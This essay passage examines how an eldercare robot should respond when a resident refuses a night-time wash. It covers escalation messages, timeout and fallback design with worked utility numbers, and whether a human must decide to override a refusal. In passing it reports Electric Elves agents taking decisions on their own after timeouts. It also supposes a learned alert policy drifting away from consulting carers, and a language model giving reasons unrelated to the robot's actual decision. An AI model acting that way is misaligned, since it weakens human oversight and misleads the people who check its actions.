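There are good reasons to let her refuse the call. She may be ashamed of the wet bed, and the night worker is a man. If she lived at home and the robot called her daughter, the call might start a conversation about moving her into care. Probably the most serious objection to an automatic call is that it could deter her from refusing the robot's help. If the night worker handled her roughly last week, she may be afraid of him. She might learn that pushing the robot's arm away brings him to her bedside, and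 stop pushing. The robot would then record fewer refusals, and the care home might conclude that she had got used to it.

There are also reasons to call a carer even when the person refuses the call. Someone who has fallen may have hit her head, and the injury may be what makes her refuse. Internal bleeding can get worse while the robot waits for her to change her mind. She may also be refusing under pressure, for instance because a relative who pushed her is in the room. A call intrudes less than a wash, because it does not involve touching her and whoever receives it can still decide to leave her alone. And if nobody hears about her refusal, nobody can take responsibility for what happens next, which defeats much of the purpose of handing the decision to a human carer.

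These arguments mostly concern different situations. When a person's life may be at risk, the robot should call for help even if she objects, and tell her that it is calling. A wet bed doesn't put her life at risk, so the robot has more room to accommodate her wishes.

The robot could ask the resident whether she would prefer a different carer. She may object to the night worker and not to help in general, in which case calling someone else would solve the problem, if the home has another carer on duty. If she repeatedly objects to the same worker, someone other than that worker should see the record.

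The robot could also inform the night worker without asking him to come. It would report that Mrs Ward is wet, has refused a wash and does not want a visit. He could then respect her wish or go anyway. She would lose little privacy in a care home, where the day staff will find the sheets in the morning. In her own home, a message to her daughter might reveal something she could otherwise have kept to herself, so the case for letting her refuse even the message is stronger there.

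### Notifying someone when the harm is large enough

Under ALMI's rule, an objection counts as a prohibition for a fixed time. An older approach weighs the objection against the harm of doing nothing. *Machine Ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2007) describes EthEl, a prototype that reminds a patient to take medicine and notifies an overseer, most likely a doctor, when a refusal becomes serious enough.

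The overseer gives EthEl five pieces of information about each medicine:

- when the dose is due
- the most harm that missing it could do, for example none, some or considerable
- how many hours it would take for that harm to occur
- the most good the dose could do
- how many hours it would take for that good to be lost

From these, EthEl calculates how the harm and the lost benefit grow after the dose is due. As they grow, the score for notifying the overseer rises and the score for not notifying falls. EthEl compares the two scores using a principle that treats harm as more serious than lost benefit. It notifies the overseer once the patient has disregarded the reminders and the comparison favours notifying.

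Suppose that harm rises at a steady rate, that considerable harm scores 2, and that the system notifies the doctor at a score of 1. These are simplifying assumptions, not EthEl's settings. If missing a tablet does considerable harm after eight hours, the system notifies the doctor four hours after the dose was due. If the harm takes only two hours, it notifies the doctor after one. If a tablet does a little good but missing it does no harm, the system would never call.

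In later work, the call itself counts against the patient's autonomy. The slides by Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, include an example table that scores six actions against seven duties. For respect for autonomy, notifying somebody scores −2 (the worst score in the table), warning the patient scores −1, and the other four actions score 0. In the example situation, the robot chooses to remind the patient. Under this scoring, the robot needs a good enough reason to call, which a simple "if refused, call" rule does not require. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) report putting the approach into both a simulated and a real eldercare robot.

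SLEEC rules can also have a robot override a refusal of medicine. Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025), in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, wrote rules for a hypothetical care robot whose user refuses a dose. If the medicine is critical and urgent, such as insulin, the robot administers it and calls support within one minute. If it is critical but less urgent, the robot has two hours. The robot gives the medicine despite the refusal, without pausing for anyone to decide about that particular dose. Townsend and colleagues state that human stakeholders make the choice when they write the rules, and the robot carries it out.

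If the medicine is not critical, like a vitamin tablet, the robot accepts the refusal and counts it. At the tenth refusal in a row it calls support, and in one passage Townsend and colleagues have the support team give the medicine. But ten refusals are fairly good evidence that the person does not want the tablet. EthEl would leave her alone, provided the doctor had entered no harm from missing the tablet and only a small benefit from taking it. Counting is still useful because a nurse may learn from ten missed doses that something has changed. That would be a reason to talk to the person, but it wouldn't justify giving her the tablet.

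The formal version of these rules also contains a mistake that a conflict checker would not catch, because the coded rule is consistent with itself. The prose version gives a critical medicine of moderate urgency the two-hour limit, but the code applies that limit only when urgency is low, so the robot would give a moderately urgent medicine within a minute. To find the mistake, somebody has to compare the code with what the stakeholders wanted.

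EthEl's method seems to suit Mrs Ward better. The harm from a wet bed grows over hours, and a nurse could estimate how quickly from the state of Mrs Ward's skin. The method is less suitable for deciding whether to stop the wash, because her refusal should take effect at once, even if a delay would do little harm.

### A robot that applies the rules as it works

Checking SLEEC rules on paper does not show that a working robot can apply them. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) describes software built to apply them. One component turns sensor readings into conditions such as "the user is not exercising". A second works out which rules apply and what they require, and a third turns the result into tasks that override whatever the robot had planned.

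One set of nine rules, written for a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre for people with diabetes, includes several that can lead the robot to call a nurse. If the exercises cause a patient physical problems, the robot suspends the session, tells the patient and alerts the nurse. If a patient is asleep at mealtime, the robot tries gently to wake them, and alerts the nurse if they are still asleep after five minutes. If the room is too warm and a patient who values privacy does not agree to leave the door open, the robot closes the door and alerts the nurse instead of starting the session.

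De Sanctis and colleagues ran 750 test cases with randomly chosen conditions. The software selected the correct response in all of them, taking 76.1 milliseconds on average and 104 at most. In tests with much larger invented sets of rules, processing time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but stayed below about 300 milliseconds for some sets of around 300 clauses. Speed is therefore not much of an obstacle. Mrs Ward will wait minutes for someone to arrive, so she will not notice a tenth of a second before the robot calls.

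In these tests, however, a small Turtlebot robot stood in for the humanoid, and software, not the robot's sensors, supplied conditions such as whether anybody was in pain. De Sanctis and colleagues also demonstrated one rule, about exercise, on a real humanoid called ARI. That prototype does not yet handle time limits, which most escalation rules need.

The order of the "unless" clauses in the exercise rule also affects when the robot alerts a nurse. When a patient stops exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. If the patient has done too few repetitions, it encourages them. If it has already encouraged them, it asks on its screen how they want to proceed. The clause about physical problems applies only after these, so a patient who stops because her knee hurts would get encouragement before the robot alerted a nurse.

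De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order to avoid unnecessary interruptions, and they say the robot's basic programming should deal with severe problems separately. But in the version of SLEEC that Calinescu and colleagues describe, an "unless" condition does not depend on the earlier ones, so a painful knee would lead to an alert straight away. Two engineers could therefore each build a robot from the same sentence, and only one of the robots would call the nurse. Mrs Ward's robot might or might not have to coax her before it may call anyone, depending on which version it follows.

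Four academics who work on SLEEC reviewed the nine rules, but no patients or nurses did. None of the rules allows a patient to refuse the alert. The software's perfect test score shows that it follows the rules as written, so the quality of care still depends on who wrote them.

### What the message to the night worker should contain

All of these rules treat the call as a single action, such as "alert the nurse" or "call emergency support", and don't specify what the robot should tell the person it calls. This hardly matters for a fire, but it matters a great deal for a refused wash, because the night worker who must then decide what to do has little other information.

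A poor message would be "Hygiene task incomplete. Approve retry?" It is accurate, but it hides the refusal and offers him only one thing to approve. A better one might read:

> Room 12, Mrs Ward, 3.04 a.m. This is not an emergency. The robot stopped washing her because she pushed the robot's arm away and said "get off". The arm is clear of her. She is lying on her back, covered, in a wet nightdress on a wet sheet. She has sore skin on her left hip. Under her care plan, she should be dry within the hour. She says she does not want anyone to come. You can visit, leave her until a time you choose, or have the robot ask her again.

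The message gives her words and movements because a label such as "agitated" or "non-compliant" would already be an unflattering interpretation. If the robot registered only an unexplained force, it should report that and add that a caught sleeve could have caused it. The worker also needs to know what position she is in, because he might reasonably leave her for half an hour if she is covered and comfortable, but not if she is half undressed and cold.

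The carer needs to know about the sore hip and the care plan to see why the wash cannot wait until morning. Otherwise he might leave her too long. He also needs to know that she objected to a visit, so that he can take her wish to be left alone into account before going to her room. It would help to add what has worked before, for example that she refused the robot on Tuesday but let a carer called Amina wash her ten minutes later. The message should not get much longer than this, though, since he may be reading it while helping another resident.

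The robot should not send a photograph by default. It would tell him more than a description, but it would also put a picture of a woman in a wet nightdress on his phone. His locked screen could show just the room number and "not an emergency", with the rest of the text visible once he unlocks it. If the responder were a relative, the robot should probably leave out the medical details unless Mrs Ward had agreed to share them.

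Under De Sanctis and colleagues' rule for sharing information, a robot shares a patient's training or medical data on request unless the patient has not consented or the person asking has no authority to see it. The rule does not cover what the robot puts in an alert, because nobody requests an alert. If the nurse replied "what's wrong with her?", the rule would apply, and the robot would have to refuse to answer without the patient's consent. When the robot first starts work with a resident, the resident should therefore be asked to consent to its sharing enough information to explain a call.

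At the end of the message, the option to leave Mrs Ward alone has to be as easy to select as another attempt, or a tired worker will tap whichever button makes the alert go away. Even a good message cannot ensure that he has the time or the authority to choose freely, and he may not answer at all. Meanwhile, the robot should tell her in a short sentence whom it has alerted and whether he is coming, so that she is not surprised if he opens her door at ten past three.

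## How long the robot should wait, and what it should do next

The night worker may read the message at once, or he may be helping someone who has fallen and not look at his phone for an hour. The designer therefore has to set a *timeout*, which is the longest the robot will wait for an answer, and a *fallback*, which is what it does if nobody answers by then. Mrs Ward is wet and awake in the meantime, and the harm or discomfort that builds up until someone decides is the *wait cost*.

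Some of the most useful experience with timeouts comes from an office, where the worst that happened was a cancelled meeting.

### The Electric Elves

From June to December 2000, about a dozen software assistants called the Electric Elves ran day and night at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. Each assistant, named Friday after Robinson Crusoe's servant, worked for one person. It rescheduled meetings when its user was late, offered its user as a speaker and ordered lunch. The team built the assistants to study how software agents coordinate with each other. According to its retrospective, *Electric Elves* (2008), the team had not anticipated several questions, including when an agent should decide for itself.

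*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) describes what went wrong. Friday learned from its user's past choices which decisions to make alone and which to hand over, but once it had handed one over, it waited indefinitely for a reply. If the user did not reply, colleagues were left waiting in the meeting room without news.

The team then gave users five minutes to answer, after which Friday decided by itself. This worked better at first, but round-the-clock use produced some spectacular mistakes:

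- Pynadath's agent got no answer in time and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting.
- Tambe's agent got no answer in time and volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give.
- Tambe's agent wrongly cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from a few examples.
- One agent postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

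The cancelled research meeting shows the basic flaw in the timeout. Friday had asked Pynadath because it was bad at making this decision itself, and after five minutes without a reply, the timeout returned the decision to Friday, which was no better at making it. The unwanted presentation has the same cause, and it is closer to Mrs Ward's case because the fallback committed someone to something he had not agreed to.

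The director's meeting was more a failure of judgment than of timing, but it suggests that a fallback should depend on how much damage a mistake would do. The 50 postponements show that a harmless step can become a nuisance if repeated. A robot would make the same mistake if it asked Mrs Ward every five minutes until breakfast whether she was ready for her wash.

Five minutes was also the wrong length for most situations. Users took an average of five minutes to answer a message on their desk computer, an hour on a handheld device, and about two days if the question was whether to give a talk. Scerri and colleagues assume that a reply is equally likely in every minute. On that assumption, 63% of desk users would answer within five minutes, but only 8% of handheld users would. With a five-minute limit, Friday therefore nearly always made the decision itself when users were away from their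 desks.

### Planning the whole sequence in advance

Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed timer with a transfer-of-control strategy, a plan for who holds the decision, in what order, and for how long. They write H for the human and A for the agent, so H(5)A means the agent asks the human, waits up to five minutes, and then decides itself. H alone means the agent waits indefinitely. A strategy can include several people, so a care robot could ask the night worker and then a nurse on call.

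A strategy can also include a D action, which gains time but has a drawback. Friday's usual D action was to postpone the meeting by 15 minutes, which gave the user longer to reply but annoyed the other attendees.

Choosing between strategies takes four inputs:

- **Decision quality, Q(t):** how good a decision the human or the agent would make at time *t*, on average, allowing for the chance and the cost of mistakes.
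- **Chance of a reply, P(t):** how likely the reply is to come at each moment after the call.
- **Wait cost, W(t):** the total harm done by leaving the matter undecided until time *t*.
- **The D action:** what it costs and how much it reduces the pressure of time.

The expected utility of asking the human and waiting is then

EU = ∫ P(t) × [Q(t) − W(t)] dt, taken over all times from zero onwards.

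For each moment the reply might come, the formula subtracts the loss from waiting that long from the value of the decision, then multiplies the result by the chance that the reply comes then. It adds up these results over all the moments. With a timeout *T*, the sum stops at *T*, and a second term covers the case where nobody has replied. That term subtracts W(T), the loss from waiting until *T*, from the value of the fallback, then multiplies the result by the chance of no reply by *T*.

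The rebuilt agents worked out a suitable strategy for each situation, and their calculations gave any postponement after the third such a large penalty that they would never choose it. None of the four mistakes happened again. In most of the remaining errors, Friday asked a few minutes sooner than it had to. These results come from real use, covering nearly 700 meetings over seven months, but the ten users belonged to one research group that included all three authors, and no one was waiting for physical care.

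### Mrs Ward's wait in numbers

We can apply the formula to her case with invented numbers. A decision by the night worker is worth 10. Backing away and leaving the wash to the day staff is worth 4, which already accounts for the hours she will spend damp. Continuing despite her refusal is worth −20. Each minute of waiting subtracts 0.2, because she is cold and cannot sleep with a robot standing by her bed.

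Suppose the worker's reply times follow an exponential distribution, so that his chance of replying in the next minute is the same however long the robot has already waited. If his mean reply time is *m* minutes, the delay subtracts 0.2*m* on average, so waiting is worth 10 − 0.2*m*. With a mean of 10 minutes, waiting is worth 8, which is better than withdrawing, so the robot should wait. With a mean of 60 minutes, waiting is worth −2, so the robot should withdraw at once. The two options are equally good at a mean of 30 minutes.

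The robot could also take a D action. Mrs Ward refuses to be washed, but she might accept a towel, a dry nightdress, a dry pad to lie on and a warm blanket. If the robot can make her dry, covered and warm this way without force, and doing so subtracts 1 and each further minute of waiting subtracts only 0.02, then an average wait of an hour is worth 10 − 1 − 1.2 = 7.8.

| Strategy | Mean reply 10 minutes | Mean reply 60 minutes |
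|---|---|---|
| Withdraw at once | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Wait until he answers | 8.0 | −2.0 |
| Wait five minutes, then withdraw | 5.6 | 3.5 |
| Wait five minutes, then go on | −9.0 | −18.6 |
| Make her comfortable, then wait | 8.8 | 7.8 |

The five-minute timeout is never the best choice in this table, and no other timeout would do better. If *q* is the chance that he has not replied by the timeout, the strategy is worth *q* × (value of the fallback) + (1 − *q*) × (10 − 0.2*m*). This is a weighted average of two fixed numbers, so it can't exceed the larger one, and the robot should either wait for as long as it takes or not wait at all.

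Under these assumptions, the worker is as likely to answer in the next minute at 3.34 as he was at 3.04, and another minute of waiting does the same harm, so if waiting was right at 3.04, it is still right at 3.34. Scerri and colleagues derive the general result that when the chance of a reply stays constant and the harm from waiting does not accelerate, an agent that was right to hand over a decision should leave it with the human indefinitely.

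The comfort step does most of the work. It pays for itself whenever the mean reply time is longer than about five and a half minutes. (In the original model a D action sets the clock back, as postponing a meeting does. That would achieve nothing here, where every minute costs the same, so the example lowers the cost per minute instead.)

However, the 7.8 slightly overstates the advantage of waiting, because withdrawing is also worth more than 4 once Mrs Ward is dry and warm. If only a proper wash remained undone, letting her sleep might be the best option. The robot can also take this step only if she accepts it. If she pushes the towel away too, the robot is back to choosing between −2 and 4. A designer who has the robot change her nightdress anyway, and classes that as comfort, has reintroduced force.

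### When a timeout does make sense

The result depends on assumptions that often won't hold in a care home. One is that harm builds up steadily, but damp skin may tolerate the first half-hour fairly well and the third much less so. In general, the robot should keep waiting as long as the chance of a reply in the next minute, multiplied by how much better the human's decision would be than the fallback (6 in the example), is greater than the harm from waiting that minute.

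Suppose the penalty for waiting another minute starts at zero and rises by 0.02 each minute. If the mean reply time is 10 minutes, the robot should give up after 30 minutes, because 6/10 = 0.02 × 30. If the mean is 60 minutes, it should give up after five. The robot should therefore wait less time for a slower responder, though a considerate designer might well have given that responder longer.

A long silence can also mean that no reply is coming. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the worker's phone is flat and he will never answer, and that otherwise he takes 10 minutes on average to reply. Each silent minute makes the flat phone more likely. If waiting does harm at the original steady rate, the robot should withdraw after about 21 minutes, when the chance that he will ever answer has dropped to a third. If the phone confirmed delivery, the robot could detect a flat phone much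 sooner, so the designer should probably work on that before fine-tuning the timer.

The example also treats Mrs Ward's call as the only one. Waymo's driverless taxis sent many requests for help at once during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. The cars treat dead traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm, as Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) explains. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions on the Saturday of the power cut. Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) acknowledges that a spike in requests created a backlog and delayed some replies, which added to congestion on the streets.

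A fire alarm at three in the morning could wake 30 residents of a care home and cause several robots to call one carer. His average reply time then depends on how many robots are calling, so a robot that relies on last month's average will greatly underestimate the wait. Scerri and colleagues noted in 2002 that handing a user many decisions makes a prompt answer to any of them less likely.

Waymo responded by giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. That is reasonable at a junction, where everybody wants the car to move and the only doubt is whether moving is safe. But a care robot that proceeded more decisively after someone refused a wash would be using force on that person.

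Finally, the example assumes that the worker's decision is worth 10 whoever he is. Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*, tested how much a helper's knowledge matters. In an online game, people read a robot's written request for help and then had to drive the robot, connect its parts or fetch something. Players who could see labels for the controls, parts or rooms succeeded 76.2% of the time, compared with 47.9% for players who could not. Requests written by language models narrowed the gap to 73.9% against 57.5%.

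Connecting robot parts is very different from judging a refusal, so the percentages don't apply here. But the same problem arises in care, because an agency worker on his first night may not know that Mrs Ward lets Amina wash her. Suppose a right decision is worth 10 and a wrong one, an order to force the wash, is worth −20. Then he has to be right 80% of the time for asking him to be as good as withdrawing, even if he answers instantly. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that escalation does not work if the human lacks the context, time or expertise to decide.

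### Recent work on when robots should ask

Many newer robots decide whether to ask for help by measuring their own uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes KnowNo, an influential planner from 2023. KnowNo uses a statistical method to reduce the possible next actions to a shortlist, and asks for help if more than one action is left. *CoFineLLM* (2025) retrains the language model behind such a planner to make the shortlists shorter, so the robot asks less often. If the right action is not on the list, the robot halts.

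*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) also aims to prevent needless questions, and has the model infer what the person wants before it ranks the actions. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) concerns models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. It sets the threshold for asking an expert based on whether the robot completes whole tasks, because one doubtful movement can spoil the rest of the task.

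None of this would make a robot call anyone because Mrs Ward refused. If the robot is certain which movement comes next in the wash, its shortlist contains only that movement and it carries on, so her refusal has to trigger the call separately.

These methods also deal more with whether to ask than with what happens if the answer is slow. Under a rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a software agent should escalate when its chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible or the cost is over budget. The rule does not account for how long the human will take to reply.

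*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that takes into account whether a human's help is likely to be useful. The robot explores difficult terrain. From past missions, it learns to recognise when it is stuck and when a human's directions are likely to get it moving again. Twenty people supervised a four-legged Spot robot through three ten-minute sessions while also checking photographs. With the learned policy, the robot sent an average of 10.7 alerts per session, compared with 17 under fixed rules such as "call if stuck for 12 seconds". It covered 678 square metres instead of 596, and the participants reported a lower workload. Their trust in the robot did not differ significantly.

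An overloaded night worker needs fewer, better-timed calls. But the policy's reward counts an intervention as useful if the robot explores more ground afterwards, and penalises it if not. If an engineer adapted this reward to washing by measuring progress with the wash, calls to a worker who always replied "go on" would score well, while calls to one who replied "leave her alone" would be penalised. The robot would gradually stop consulting the people most inclined to respect a refusal.

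Jiang and colleagues also acknowledge that their simulation assumes people respond to alerts immediately, while real users may delay or ignore them. The simulation therefore omits the situations a timeout is meant to handle.

The study closest to care is *To Ask or Not To Ask* (Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues, 2024), on a robot that feeds people. When the robot meets an unfamiliar food, it can ask the person it is feeding how to pick it up. Too many questions are tiring, so the robot estimates how much effort each one takes, using data from 14 people with mobility limitations, three occupational therapists simulating such limitations and 89 people without any. It adjusts its questions to the higher workload of users with mobility limitations. The worked example left out the effort of answering "shall I carry on?", which Mrs Ward has to do at an hour when she would rather be asleep.

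Designers of software agents for offices have again proposed both of the Elves' early arrangements. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), an agent that escalates a decision stays suspended until somebody responds. In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a request for approval has a deadline, after which the agent follows a "safe default" that the organisation has chosen. A default is better than an indefinite wait, provided there is a safe one. An email that nobody approves can usually stay unsent without much harm. A robot caring for a woman in a wet bed has no option that is harmless for long, so the organisation setting its default would have to choose between leaving her wet and overruling her.

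### Whether silence can authorise force

If the designer has the robot go ahead with the wash when no carer responds in time, stopping only delays the wash by the length of the timeout.

Silence sometimes counts as agreement. For example, a committee may adopt a proposal unless somebody objects by noon on Monday. This is fair if all the members have received the proposal, know the rule and can easily object, and if their silence commits only themselves. But the night worker may not have seen the robot's message, or may have seen it while both his hands were full. Even if he meant his silence as a yes, the consequences would fall on Mrs Ward, who has already objected as clearly as she can.

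A better defence is that someone authorised the robot in advance, and silence is only the trigger. The manager might write in the care plan that the robot should finish the wash if nobody answers within half an hour, so at least a named person has decided. But the manager decided without knowing what the call would report, such as that Mrs Ward is terrified tonight or that her hip hurts. The robot had no reason to call if the manager already knew enough to authorise force regardless. If the call was meant to let someone spot an exception, silence is reassuring only if someone checked whether this case was one.

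Mrs Ward might have said, when she was thinking clearly, that she would rather be washed despite her protests than left wet. Her wish would be a much better authority than the manager's. But the robot would then be acting on that earlier wish, and the worker's silence would add nothing to it. Whether her earlier wish outweighs her refusal now is a hard question, and a timer doesn't help to answer it.

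Going on by default also has bad effects over time. When Scerri and colleagues varied how long users took to reply, Friday asked less often as the expected delay grew, until it decided everything alone. That is sensible for meetings, but in a care home the robot would decide alone most often when there were fewest staff. Going on would also make the shortage harder to notice, because the day staff would find clean sheets and a log full of completed washes. If the robot could only withdraw on its own, they would find wet beds after a badly staffed night and could complain about them.

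The timer would also put pressure on the worker. Some users of the Elves started turning up a minute or two early in case their agent declared them late. A night worker who knew that the robot would use force after ten minutes might leave another resident halfway through a task to get there in time.

Whatever the fallback is, the robot should record whether the carer declined to decide, the request timed out or the system failed. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a draft standard from a software company, lets an agent attach a default to a question in case nobody answers in time. It also requires that "I should not decide this" be distinguishable from a timeout or a failure. If the night worker replies that the nurse should decide, the robot should call the nurse at once. If it logs his reply as "no approval received", it may wait needlessly for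 the rest of its timeout.

### Putting a number on force

The score of −20 for force hardly matters in the example. Withdrawing is worth 4, so the robot wouldn't choose force whether it scored −5, −20 or −500.

The mean reply time matters when the alternatives are bad enough. Suppose a designer gave the robot only two options, waiting and going on. Waiting is worth 10 − 0.2*m*, where *m* is the mean reply time in minutes, so it is worth less than going on (−20) once *m* exceeds 150. The robot would then use force on Mrs Ward because the worker was likely to take more than two and a half hours to reply.

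Someone who treats refusal as a constraint would object to any finite penalty for overriding it. However large the penalty, enough minutes of mild discomfort would outweigh it and justify holding a woman down. The discomfort is also Mrs Ward's own, and she is refusing to have it relieved, so it seems perverse to use it as a reason to override her.

A defender of the formula can reply that banning force outright also gives it a weight, an infinite one, and that few people really accept this. Most would hold someone's arm still to stop her bleeding to death. That is a fair objection to an absolute ban, but it doesn't show that minutes of discomfort can add up to a reason for force. A person can allow force to prevent a death and still think that no number of damp hours amounts to an emergency. The formula adds up the discomfort with no argument for doing so, so when its result favours force,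 that result depends on the point in dispute.

Using the arithmetic to compare waiting with withdrawing is not circular, because neither involves force. A designer can therefore use it to set the timeout and exclude force from what the robot may do by itself. In the same way, the Elves software let users forbid an action in given circumstances, then looked for the best strategy among those that remained. Some users, for example, forbade their agents to move meetings to lunchtime, even when the slot looked convenient.

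If these prohibitions rule out every action in some situation, the software also forbids any earlier step that could lead to that situation. Suppose the care home forbids the robot to dress Mrs Ward against her resistance, and also forbids it to leave her undressed for more than ten minutes. If she refuses once her nightdress is off, and no carer can reach her within ten minutes, the robot has no permitted action left. So it must not take the nightdress off in the first place.

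Scerri and colleagues define a prohibition as a requirement that the chance of ever reaching the forbidden position be zero. Since anybody may refuse at any moment, under this rule the robot could undress a resident only when a human carer was certain to be free within ten minutes. With one worker for 30 residents, that would rule out most of the night-time washes the home bought the robot to do.

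## Why a person and not the robot should decide to override a refusal

If the robot may not choose force, only a human can decide to wash Mrs Ward against her will. But the night worker could be just as wrong as the robot to hold her down, and he may know less about the state of her skin. Defenders of the design therefore have to show that it matters who decides, even when both would decide the same thing.

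Their main argument is about accountability:

- Anyone who overrides a person's refusal owes that person a justification.
- Only someone who can give reasons, and whom others can hold to account, can provide one.
- A robot cannot do this.
- So a human must decide whether to override the refusal.

The argument applies only to overriding a refusal. The robot can still decide by itself to stop, withdraw or offer a blanket, because none of these goes against what Mrs Ward wants.

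### Owing reasons to someone who may not follow them

The obvious objection to the first premise is that Mrs Ward may not understand the justification. The worker can tell her that her sore hip will get worse if she stays wet, but she may not follow him, or may forget it by breakfast. An explanation she doesn't take in looks like a formality, and an objector could say that all that matters is whether the wash did her good.

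But people can owe a justification that they cannot give. A surgeon cannot explain an operation to an unconscious patient, but must still be able to defend it to her if she wakes. Other people can also hear the reasons on Mrs Ward's behalf. If she has a bruised wrist in the morning, for example, her daughter can ask why. *Relational Autonomy, Dementia, and AI-Based Care Robots* (Kropf, 2025) starts from the idea that a person's autonomy depends partly on her relationships. People close to someone with dementia can help to work out what she would want, and whoever then decides must be able to justify the decision.

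This reply also limits which reasons count. A worker may have held her down because it was quicker, but he could hardly give her that as a justification.

### Whether a robot could answer for itself

Holding someone to account can mean blaming them or asking them for an answer. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, defines a person as morally answerable if others can sensibly ask her to justify what she did. According to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), the person responsible owes an answer first and faces blame only if the answer fails. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace much of the recent disagreement about machines to an old dispute over how much weight blame should have.

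The accountability argument requires only that someone can answer for the decision, not that they can be punished for it. Having someone to punish would be a poor reason to call the night worker.

However, an answer is also easier for a robot to give. A robot with a modern language model could explain at three in the morning that Mrs Ward had been wet for an hour and that her skin was sore, probably more clearly than a tired worker could. The third premise is therefore false if it means that a robot cannot produce reasons.

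A robot's explanation for overriding a refusal may have little to do with why it acted. For example, the control policy of the lifting robot AIREC doesn't take speech or facial expressions into account. A language model attached to such a robot could generate considerate reasons for keeping hold of someone, even though none of them had affected what the robot did. A designer could avoid this by making the robot follow explicit rules and report which one it had applied. People also invent flattering reasons for what they have done, so the difference between robots and people here is one of degree.

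A robot is harder to hold to account than a person. The worker may lose his job, and he has to face Mrs Ward's daughter. He can also apologise and mean it. A robot's owner can retrain or scrap it, but it is unclear whether either would count as the robot making amends to Mrs Ward.

Some philosophers leave more room for responsible machines. Tigard argues that people can hold machines responsible in some ways but not in others. He contrasts the view that responsibility depends on facts about the agent with the view that it depends on how others respond to the agent. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues that it will be useful to have ways of holding an AI agent, or an associated entity such as its owner, accountable. One reason is that an owner may die while the agent keeps running, or may hide behind shell companies. That reason has little force here because a care home has an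 identifiable manager and a known address. The third premise is reasonable for robots that people can build now, but it may not hold for every future robot.

### Matthias and the responsibility gap

Even if the robot cannot answer for its decision, a human might be able to, as an owner answers for a dog. So it doesn't yet follow that a human must make the decision.

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of what a learning machine does. Responsibility requires control, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely between alternatives. The operator of an ordinary machine can learn from the manual what the machine will do, so she accepts responsibility by using it as instructed. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible.

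Matthias describes a vehicle on Mars that learns from its own pictures which ground is easy to cross, and then drives into a hole. The operator did not command it to go there. The programmer wrote a sound algorithm, but the vehicle collected the data behind its decision after it landed. Nobody had enough control to be responsible, which Matthias calls a responsibility gap. Society can either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face the gap.

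A robot that learned from thousands of washes how long to persist when someone pulled away would also make it hard to say who was responsible. If it held Mrs Ward by the wrist, the manager could say the robot had passed every test, and the manufacturer could say it had learned to hold on later, from residents who pulled away and then relaxed.

Having a human decide about each refusal would close the responsibility gap, but Matthias dismisses a similar solution in a footnote. His example is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. A human expert could check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but if experts were available to do that, nobody would need the program.

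This objection is serious for a home that bought robots because it was short of staff, but a carer would have to check only the refusals. In the earlier example of 800 care tasks, the detector's middle setting produced 160 calls, so the robots did four-fifths of the tasks without calling anyone. If most residents resisted most washes, Matthias's footnote would apply and the robots would save very little work.

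### Letting the makers and managers answer

Kiener denies that there is a gap. On his account, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if she was not at fault. He borrows Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver still owes the family an explanation of what happened, an assurance that he took care, and perhaps an apology.

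Kiener then replaces the driver with an AI system. Engineers, testers, compliance officers and users all helped put the lorry on the road, so there may be too many answerable people rather than too few. Ezio Di Nucci similarly argues that if a hospital's managers let a machine allocate their budget, they remain as responsible for the result as if they had allocated it themselves.

If this is right, a care home could let the robot decide about Mrs Ward and have the manager answer for the decision. This is probably the best objection to the accountability argument, but the manager might have little to say in the decision's defence. Kiener's driver can reasonably say that he did his best and that the accident was beyond his control. A robot holding Mrs Ward down is not an accident, because the robot is doing what its software selected. The engineer can explain why the robot tends to persist,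 and the manager can explain why the home bought it, but neither can explain why Mrs Ward had to be held that night, because neither considered it.

An override is easier to explain if the robot follows a fixed rule, because whoever wrote the rule can give the reason for it, and that reason covers all the cases they had in mind. For example, Townsend and colleagues' hypothetical robot gives urgent insulin despite a refusal because human stakeholders chose that rule in advance.

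The accountability argument therefore needs a further premise to show that a human must decide each case as it arises. The facts that could justify force must vary from case to case, in ways that the people who wrote the rule could not foresee. This premise is very plausible for washing. Mrs Ward may push the arm away because the water is cold, because her hip hurts, or because she was asleep, and someone has to look into it to find out which. The premise is less plausible for a few emergencies in which almost nothing she said could change the decision, so the case for a fresh human decision may be stronger for a wash than for some treatments with much higher stakes.

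### Danaher's case for leaving some choices to machines

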